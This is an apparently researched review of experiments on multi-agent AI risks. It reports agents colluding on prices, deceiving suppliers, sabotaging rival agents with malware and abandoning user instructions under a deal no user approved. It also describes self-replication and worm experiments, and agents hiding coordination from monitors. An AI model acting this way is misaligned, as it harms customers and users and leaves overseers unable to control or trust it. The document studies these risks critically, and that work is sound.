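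On average, the first agent chose lions 427 times as often as an agent that hadn't taken part in any conversation, and the sixth chose them 3.1 times as often. But conversations about random numbers also led agents to choose lions more often. Compared with the rate after those conversations, the first agent chose lions about 20 times as often and the sixth about twice as often. The researchers also tested nine other animals. At the sixth agent, they could statistically distinguish the effect from that of random numbers for only three of the ten animals.

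The choice of numbers had little effect on truthfulness. In a chain of three agents, average test scores differed by only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points between numbers the researchers had selected for making the model more truthful and numbers that made it less truthful. Scores for the most extreme numbers differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points. Holding any of these conversations had a larger effect, lowering the share of questions the model answered correctly from 78.7% under neutral instructions to about 71% to 74% on average.

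The finding matters mainly because filters would struggle to catch this kind of influence. A program that searches messages for malicious content would find only a chat about a number, and rewording the messages would not reliably remove the association. However, the associations differ between models, so a number that affects one model may do nothing to another. A group of agents that all run on the same model is therefore more exposed to this influence, just as it is more exposed to correlated failures. Weckbecker and colleagues tested only two small models, both from 2024, so the strength of the effect in current agents is uncertain.

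### The Moltbook study

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of participants at its peak. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to support the sweeping claim that a society of agents cannot continually improve itself, remain isolated from people and stay safe all at once.

Their theoretical argument concerns agents that retrain on their own output. It represents safety as an ideal distribution π\*, which gives each possible output z the probability it ought to have. P_t is the agents' actual distribution in round t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(π\*‖P_t) = Σ π\*(z) log[π\*(z)/P_t(z)], measures how far P_t is from π\*. It is zero when the distributions match and large when the agents rarely produce outputs that are probable under π\*.

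In each round, the agents learn only from a limited sample of the outputs they generate, so rare behaviour can be missing from it. If the right response to an unusual request makes up one output in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Such behaviour may disappear over many rounds, assuming that behaviour missing from the sample, along with anything similar to it, tends to become less likely in the next round.

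This reasoning supports a weaker conclusion than impossibility. Isolated agents cannot gain information about π\*, but it is mathematically possible for them to keep all they started with. They lose it only if some safe behaviour has already become rare and the assumption about missing behaviour holds. The divergence also grows if the agents start repeating a few safe replies, which would make them less useful but not dangerous.

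The Moltbook cases are individual discussions. In one, agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism. In another, agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation, which some of them called hypothetical. Wang and colleagues describe a third case as a collusion attack. In that case, an agent posted an access key and others joked about it, but they also warned against using the key and advised replacing it.

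These discussions contain some alarming behaviour, but they don't test the theory. None of them covers the same agents across rounds of retraining, so they cannot show that the agents became less safe. Moltbook was also not isolated from people, and Wang and colleagues call it "open-ended" in one passage and "closed" in another.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined 1.4 million Moltbook posts published up to 18 March 2026. They found about 2,000 posts meant to spread an idea from agent to agent, but these attempts probably all failed. In most cases a few accounts produced nearly all the posts, and the activity died out when they stopped. The only partial exception was Crustafarianism, a religion that attracted more independent posts. Even so, one agent wrote most of the posts about it, and people who had heard of the religion may have encouraged their agents to join.

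Wang and colleagues' separate laboratory experiment comes closer to the theory. Groups of agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small model, learned from one another over 20 rounds. In the group that retrained its model, the average harmfulness of answers to hostile prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness fell. A second group kept the same model but stored summaries of its conversations in memory. Its resistance to hostile prompts declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the agents stored and repeated one another's mistakes.

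The experiment is evidence that learning from other agents, whether through training or memory, can make a small model less safe. But the model already gave harmful answers at the start, and no comparison group received outside corrections, so the results don't establish that isolation caused the decline.

### Forgetting, error or a new goal?

These measurements leave room to doubt that any agent acquired a new goal. The agents may have forgotten an instruction, misread it or lost track of a long task. In that case, their behaviour would still have changed without their operators' permission, but they would not necessarily be misaligned.

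The drift scores cannot show whether an agent is pursuing profit or is just broken. Arike and colleagues count as drift both the money an agent leaves uninvested and the money it spends on the wrong shares. In their experiment with nonsense replies, an agent that only repeated the nonsense and never traded would therefore have received the maximum score.

Several results support the sceptic. In the takeover experiment with a change of goal, many newer models identified the correct goal and put new money into the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. In another takeover test, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently once the instructions made that requirement explicit.

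Long filler text mostly did less damage than a long period of pursuing another goal, so simple forgetting does not explain everything. Arike and colleagues also asked agents to state their goals at the end of some runs. GPT-4o mini named the competing goal in a large majority of these runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But an agent might infer its goal from the record of its trades, so its answer could be another product of imitation.

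Better experiments could separate these explanations. If reminding an agent of its original goal restores its conduct, forgetting becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers could also test agents in a situation where the competing goal requires an action they have never taken. An agent that only imitates its record would have nothing to copy, but one that wanted profit would look for the profitable action. Adding a third kind of share, bad for both profits and emissions, would help identify random mistakes, because an agent choosing at random would sometimes buy it. With only two kinds, every wrong purchase looks like a move towards the competing goal.

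Questioning agents privately can reveal changes that their conversation does not show. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) examines how a few agents that repeat a false claim can mislead a group, and compares what the other agents say publicly with what they answer privately. An agent may never endorse the claim in the discussion but still give it as its own answer later. Even a private answer reflects only what is in the agent's context at the time, and a differently worded question might produce a different answer.

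The coding teams provide the strongest evidence that agents adopted a new goal. Agents that took up whale welfare wrote code for interpreting whale calls and planned to contact researchers, which forgetting cannot explain. But the experimenters had planted that goal. In the stock-trading tests, where agents were influenced only by pressure and by their own or another model's record, imitation and error explain most of the drift at least as well as a new goal does.

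## Experiments on collusion: when agents coordinate against their operators

Agents can collude while still pursuing the goals their operators gave them. For example, two agents that seek profit may find that they earn more by cooperating than by competing. Researchers study this by putting several agents in one market, business or codebase and recording whether they start to work together in ways nobody requested.

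Agents coordinate tacitly when they adjust to one another without exchanging messages, like two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and keep their prices high. In open coordination, they agree in messages that anyone with access could read, such as an email proposing a minimum price. In hidden communication, they exchange messages that look innocent but carry a second meaning. An investigator who reads all the agents' messages will find an open agreement, may miss a hidden one, and will find nothing if the coordination was tacit.

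### High prices without an agreement

Economists studied tacit coordination long before language models existed. Suppose three shops sell a drink that costs them 10 euros, and they compete for 100 customers a day. The customers all go to the cheapest shop, or split evenly if prices are equal. Competition pushes the price down towards 10. If all three charge 15 instead, each earns about 167 euros a day. A shop that drops to 14.99 takes every customer and earns 499 euros that day, but it earns nothing afterwards if the others retaliate by selling at cost from then on.

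If there are n shops and the market continues for another day with probability δ, keeping the high price pays when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is two-thirds for three shops and seven-eighths for eight, so high prices are harder to sustain when there are more shops. The shops can sustain them without talking, because they only need to see one another's prices and expect retaliation for undercutting.

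*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that simple learning programs could discover how to collude by trial and error. Nobody told the programs to collude and they could not send messages, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other punished it with a cut of its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found similar results with GPT-4 agents, which quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices rose.

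Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game among three to eight Claude agents. Each paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

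The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are weaker evidence. Competing shops with equal costs also end up charging the same price, just above cost. Tacit collusion would require a price well above that, but Anthropic does not report the price the agents settled on.

Agents on the same model may also act alike without responding to one another. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment independently chose the same name for their code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, the agents all adopted one strategy and cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. A third group flooded a shared job queue with limited capacity. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. These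 agents harmed themselves by acting alike, without agreement or retaliation. Researchers can distinguish similarity from tacit collusion by changing one agent's price and watching whether the others punish it, as Calvano and colleagues did.

### Are coordinated agents more capable?

Collusion is more dangerous if a group can do things its members could not do alone. To measure the benefit of working together, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned its own section of code.

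With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 10 flaws per million tokens for the group and about 3 for the independent agents. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, and Anthropic had confined the independent agents to that code. Within the core code, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3, which Anthropic regards as comparable. Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from being free to search other code, where flaws were easier to find.

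The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than either alone. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Anderson argues that coordination already matters more in real attacks than in this test. A group can take more actions before defenders respond, and one agent can tell another to check its section of code for a weakness that the second agent would not have thought to look for there.

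Agents had more difficulty when their work was interdependent. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 code changes when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running on Claude Opus 4.6, but often abandoned them because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only those running on Claude Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high acceptance rate. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive did not help much.

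Anthropic also tested how well agents judge what their peers tell them. In one test, an agent chose between options, such as travel routes, using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. When the liar lied most often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases and groups running other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. An agent that defers to its group in this way might also go along with a bad plan, but neither test included one.

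### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In one experiment, Anthropic started three instances of one model and told each to translate the same program, on a shared server, into a different programming language. These tasks put the instances in conflict, though none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

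All the models quickly assumed the other agents were deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others' with increasingly aggressive malicious software, some of it self-replicating. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the server and disguised harmful code as another agent's. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its rivals' access, noted that this might harm "real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

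Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution. The rest never settled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that they had received conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

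In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce, so the 98% figure does not mean that Mythos 5 rarely attacked. An operator who looked only at the final state would miss the sabotage. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at cooperating and may take forceful action sooner.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute without human involvement. They held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers handed the codebase to the winner. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned itself not to be seen doing so. The contest ended the fighting, but two agents abandoned their users' instructions under a deal no user had approved.

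### Cartels in a vending-machine business

Vending-Bench tests conflict and collusion in a longer simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. The instructions tell each agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so the results do not show how a model would behave under an ordinary company's rules.

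Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, also works with Anthropic, whose models feature in many of these results. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic traced some of this to training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the company had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and then found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic removed the training for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same behaviour in Vending-Bench.

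Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often than earlier models. In one case, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they broke the agreed price. Anderson describes the behaviour as having disappeared, but only the other deception and the attempts to gain power over competitors did. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons.

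The change in training also left the model with less money. At the highest setting for reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 finished with an average of $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. But the training may not explain the whole drop. Opus 4.8 made $5,787 at a lower effort setting, and Andon Labs suspects that at the highest setting it wrote so much reasoning that the harness had to summarise its history more than twice as often, so it forgot more.

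The next model, Claude Fable 5, colluded more. In five Arena runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and the proportion about coordination was more than twice as high.

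Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Knowing that no real customers existed seems to have made this easier. It might therefore behave better in a real shop, but a test in which it broke a rule it had just stated is no basis for assuming so. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both GPT-5.5, which refused every cartel, and Opus 4.8.

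Agents can also break their agreements with one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms during a simulated vending contest. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers. Days earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 had rated it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Both results can be accurate, because an average over many situations may hide bad conduct in a competitive one.

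Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The cartels seen earlier had gone by September, so counting only cartels would have shown a clear improvement and missed the deception.

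### Groups that behave worse than their members

The vending agents were competitors, but agents in the same organisation can also behave worse together. Anderson cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model did alone. Contact with the group may make each agent behave worse, or the organisation may make worse decisions even if no agent has changed, for instance because each handles only a part of the task that looks harmless. Questioning the agents separately afterwards could help show which explanation is right, since they should still behave worse alone only if the group changed them.

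Emergence AI, which develops AI for businesses, ran eight simulations of how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. It concluded that agents working together have little trouble evading safety rules and breaking out of their assigned limits, as reported in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026). Eight simulations can show that this is possible, but they are too few to estimate how often it would happen. To show that teamwork made the difference, the researchers would also need to compare the groups with single agents under the same restrictions. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in how companies see the risk, because it serves companies that are adopting agents.

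*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren et al., 2025) presents a benchmark that simulates a social platform on which malicious agents cooperate to defraud others. It covers 28 kinds of online fraud, spanning public posts and private conversations. The researchers examined how the success of fraud depends on conversation length and on how active the agents are. They also tested defences, including warnings on suspicious content, a model that blocks suspected fraudsters, and information-sharing among potential victims. Some malicious agents adapted to these defences. The researchers assigned the agents their fraudulent role, so the benchmark measures what agents can do together but not whether they would take up fraud unprompted.

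### Hidden messages

Agents could also hide their coordination inside ordinary text. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani and colleagues (2024) formalised this problem and tested whether models could pass information without an observer noticing. Models at the time had limited ability to do so, but GPT-4 was markedly better than its predecessors.

The agents in the 2026 experiments had little need for such skill. Anthropic's pricing agents and the vending agents made their agreements in plain English. OpenAI's test agents set up a message board in July 2026 where nobody was looking for messages, but the location did not disguise what the messages meant. Reading agents' messages is therefore still useful, provided the operator knows every place where agents can leave them.

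Anderson warns that training could change this. Training agents to work together under limits on tokens and turns rewards brief messages, which may become harder for people to read. If developers also penalise collusion whenever a monitoring model detects it, agents may learn to hide collusion instead of avoiding it.

### When coordination counts as collusion

Several of these experiments are hard to classify, even if collusion is defined as unsanctioned coordination against operators or third parties. A shop's owner may want a cartel. If the owner told the agent to do whatever it takes, it is unclear whether the owner approved the cartel, though customers pay more either way. The fraud benchmark is similarly hard to classify, because when criminals order their agents to cooperate in a fraud, victims suffer but the operators have sanctioned the coordination, which makes it misuse and not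 collusion in the strict sense.

Competition law offers one way to distinguish collusion from independent pricing. In the United States and the European Union, it generally forbids agreements to fix prices but usually allows a firm to watch its rivals and independently match their prices. This distinction is easy to apply to the vending agents' emails. It is less helpful when agents running on the same model reach the same high price without communicating, because there may be no agreement to find even though the harm to customers is the same.

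The truces over the shared codebase are harder to judge. Three agents that stop fighting and ask a person to choose have coordinated without permission, but they have left the decision to the people in charge. The agents that held a contest made the decision themselves, which left two users worse off. An operator could permit the truce and forbid the contest with a rule based on who decides. Agents could agree among themselves to pause and report a conflict, but not to give up an instruction.

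### Why preventing collusion can cause conflict

Training agents to distrust one another and stick to their own instructions might prevent collusion, but it could also worsen conflicts like the one in which agents sabotaged one another's code. Those agents were already too quick to assume hostility and too slow to question their instructions. Training them to defer to others might have prevented that conflict, but an agent that readily gives up its task when a group asks will also be easier to recruit into collusion. Anderson notes that OpenAI believes the deference seen in July 2026 arose partly because it had trained agents to work under a coordinating agent.

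Competition between agents also causes problems. Anderson expects that training on tasks such as making money will encourage exploitation and attempts to gain power over other agents. If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, agents may claim undue credit or hide their work from other agents. The opposite risk is that agents become easier to exploit. Opus 4.8 fell for more scams after Anthropic removed the training that had encouraged dishonesty.

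However, an agent can be both collusive and aggressive. Opus 4.7, trained to resist hostile agents, formed cartels and threatened rivals, and Opus 4.8 used the threat of a price war to hold a cartel together. GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel and still finished ahead of the model that proposed them. A developer may therefore be able to reduce collusion without making an agent gullible or aggressive, but has to test for all three together. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and calls the work "unsettled science".

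Some of the solution may lie outside the model. Anthropic points out that people manage trust through reputations, courts that discount testimony from interested parties, and colleagues who remember who lied, rather than by being equally suspicious of everyone. Agents mostly lack these safeguards and enter a market with no reputation to lose. An operator could begin to build reputations by giving each agent a lasting identity and a record of its past agreements, but a reputation for keeping promises would also make an agent a more reliable member of a cartel.

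## Experiments on self-replication: what agents can copy, and under what conditions

Some of the agents that fought over a shared codebase wrote self-replicating malware. Copying a program is much easier than copying the agent that wrote it, because a working agent needs a model, a harness, instructions and a computer that can run them. Researchers have tested how much of this an agent can set up by itself.

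### A prompt, a persona or a model

A prompt can spread among agents that are already running, like the messages that agents saved and passed on in the experiments on spreading ideas. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Cohen and colleagues demonstrated such a prompt in 2024. To stop one, operators have to delete the copies left in inboxes and memories and make their agents ignore requests to pass it on. Each operator can protect its own agents without anyone else's help.

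An agent's persona and harness can also spread while the model stays where it is. *Personality self-replicators* describes this risk for agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source harness, and rely on a model that someone else runs. Such an agent could replicate by copying both to another computer and connecting to the same model. The model's provider can cut off the copies by closing their accounts, if it can distinguish them from ordinary customers. But the copies might switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to the essay, these agents are not a likely existential threat, but would be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses. The essay also warns that evolution could quickly make the problem worse, since the versions that spread best would become the most common.

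Third, an agent could copy the model's weights along with its harness and instructions. The copy then needs no provider, so no one can stop it by closing an account, and defenders must find and clean every machine that runs it. They can't count on the model's safety training either, because anyone who has the weights can remove it.

Copying weights is the hardest of the three. One of the models in Air and colleagues' experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive graphics processors (GPUs). An agent that runs on a commercial model such as Claude or GPT would also have to steal the weights first, because they stay on the company's servers and the agent only exchanges text with those servers.

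### RepliBench: testing the steps separately

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities an agent needs to replicate itself: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of storage, setting up a copy on other computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. None of the leading models they tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving quickly.

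The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. One of the harder tasks required an agent to deploy a copy of itself across a network and then tested whether the copy could do the same.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but a pass required only one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts would pass more than half the time. Success on separate tasks also overstates what a model can do in sequence. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of four steps, it completes all four only 41% of the time. AISI did not claim that a model able to complete each task separately could carry out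 the whole process.

Pan and colleagues tested more of the sequence in the same year. They gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, direct access to another machine, so it did not have to break in. The agent copied itself there in 70% of attempts.

### Palisade's experiment with hacked servers

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade reported more than 1,000 runs in which an agent also had to break into the server where it was to install a working copy of a model. Most runs used an isolated environment with two simulated computers. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a single, easily exploited weakness. The researchers gave the agent one prompt telling it to break in and replicate, and no further help. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

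The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The table shows the results for the first server.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
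| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The success rate rose from 2 in 36 runs for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 29 in 36 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36, so better hacking does not explain the rise. Opus 4's failures came afterwards, when it had to transfer the weights and get the copy running. Because the server was so easy to break into, the experiment provides little evidence about whether Opus 4.6 is better at entering a well-defended one.

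The Claude results also don't show that Claude can replicate itself. Opus 4.6 left a Qwen model behind, and any further spread would have depended on that less capable model.

Air and colleagues emphasise that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 at 33%. However, the Qwen model had an easier setup. It copied its own smaller set of weights to a machine with one GPU, and it divided the work between two agents, one to break in and one to install the copy, whereas GPT-5.4 worked alone.

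To test whether a copy could make further copies, the researchers saved the state of successfully attacked machines and started new runs from them. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 9 of 47 runs on the first server, 10 of 114 on the second and 6 of 94 on the third. An agent with only one attempt at each server would copy itself to all three about once in a thousand tries.

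Qwen3.6-27B did complete such a chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it a single prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued. They had chosen the four machines in advance and set up each one so that the agent would find the next under the same name. Because this was a single run, it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

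In a minority of successful runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did so most often. A company that watches only for large transfers between its own machines could therefore miss a new copy.

### A worm on a simulated company network

A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads from machine to machine without human help. Traditional worms such as WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carry a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so repairing those weaknesses stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released it on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers,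 workstations and household or office devices.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and put working copies on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The copies made further copies for 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The worm also used published security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model had finished training. Installing security updates would still help against such a worm, but companies would have less time to do it.

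Only some of the 20.4 copies included the model's weights. Few devices can run a language model, so the worm installed the weights only on machines with a suitable GPU. On other machines it installed just its harness, which sent requests to a GPU machine that the worm already controlled. At the start of each run, GPU machines outside the network ran the model, to represent an earlier stage of the worm's spread.

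This arrangement combines the second and third kinds of spread. The worm doesn't depend on a commercial provider, so no company can cut it off. If defenders disable one GPU machine, the other copies send their requests to another. But a copy without a GPU can't run the model itself, so defenders could stop most of the worm by finding and disabling the relatively few machines that have one.

The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. Such models had seemed too weak for this work in earlier evaluations. Guan and colleagues think the models could reason well enough but lacked technical knowledge, which the researchers' harness supplied when needed. The harness also broke the attack into short stages and made the agent abandon plans that kept failing. If Guan and colleagues are right, tests that use a simple harness underestimate what small models can do.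 Individual attacks often failed, and the worm succeeded largely because its copies kept trying.

Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attempt failed. The researchers placed all their containment outside the simulated machines, where the worm couldn't reach it. They have withheld many details of the worm's design.

### Household devices

GPU machines are expensive, and their owners tend to look after them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could spread over cheap household devices instead. Their three main experiments each tested a different part of the problem.

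The researchers first tested whether cheap devices could run a fairly capable model. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need about 14 hours to write the 20,000 tokens that a modest task might take. The researchers split up the model themselves, so this experiment did not involve an agent copying anything.

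The next experiment tested whether a small model could install another one on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of device. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, adds that small models got better at this when they left notes for later copies, with success rates rising from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. These notes passed on solutions, unlike the records in the stock-trading tests, which passed on an earlier model's mistakes.

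The third experiment came closest to self-replication. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and told an agent to spread across them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. No other open-weight model completed the whole process.

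However, GLM-5.2 ran on another server and installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters instead of copying itself, because the imitation devices were too small for it. The devices also accepted connections without a login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman themselves describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

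A home test by Saxton (2026), described in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, illustrates that a model may fit on a device but be unable to do the work. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote faster than a person reads and passed six of eight simple checks, but it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices. A version with 4 billion parameters needed more memory than the computer had free. The test covered one device on one evening, and the model was far smaller than any that Zhou and Freeman found capable of installing another model.

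Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on their test by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, which assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. In their October results, the small models had not matched GLM-5.2, because they completed many separate steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Checking the prediction would require repeating the eight-device test with newer small models.

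Palisade's results from May offer some support, because Qwen3.6-27B is below the 30-billion-parameter limit and had already copied itself end to end, though on servers with powerful GPUs and using familiar software. Even if a small model passes the eight-device test by the deadline, it will have to fit on the devices it attacks.

### Objections and replies

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that Anthropic's test was "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Palisade's study met a similar reception. Live Science, in the headline of *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, also reported that experts thought it was too soon to panic.

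All three research teams accept that their targets were easy. Palisade's servers each had one weakness, lacked the usual defences, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. Every machine on the Toronto team's network had at least one known weakness, and none ran software to detect or stop an attack. Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution is about what happens after a break-in, and that other research shows agents getting better at hacking. Guan and colleagues reply that neglected machines with such weaknesses are common in real companies. Both replies are fair defences of what the experiments measured, but the success rates apply only to machines that an agent can already enter. Even with every machine vulnerable, the Toronto worm failed to copy itself to more than a third of them in a week.

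Air and colleagues consider two ways self-replication could happen. A person could release a self-replicating agent on purpose, or an agent could start copying itself on its own initiative. The explicit instructions in these experiments matter less in the first case, because that person would also tell the agent to spread. The objection to them holds in the second case, because the experiments tested whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so without being told.

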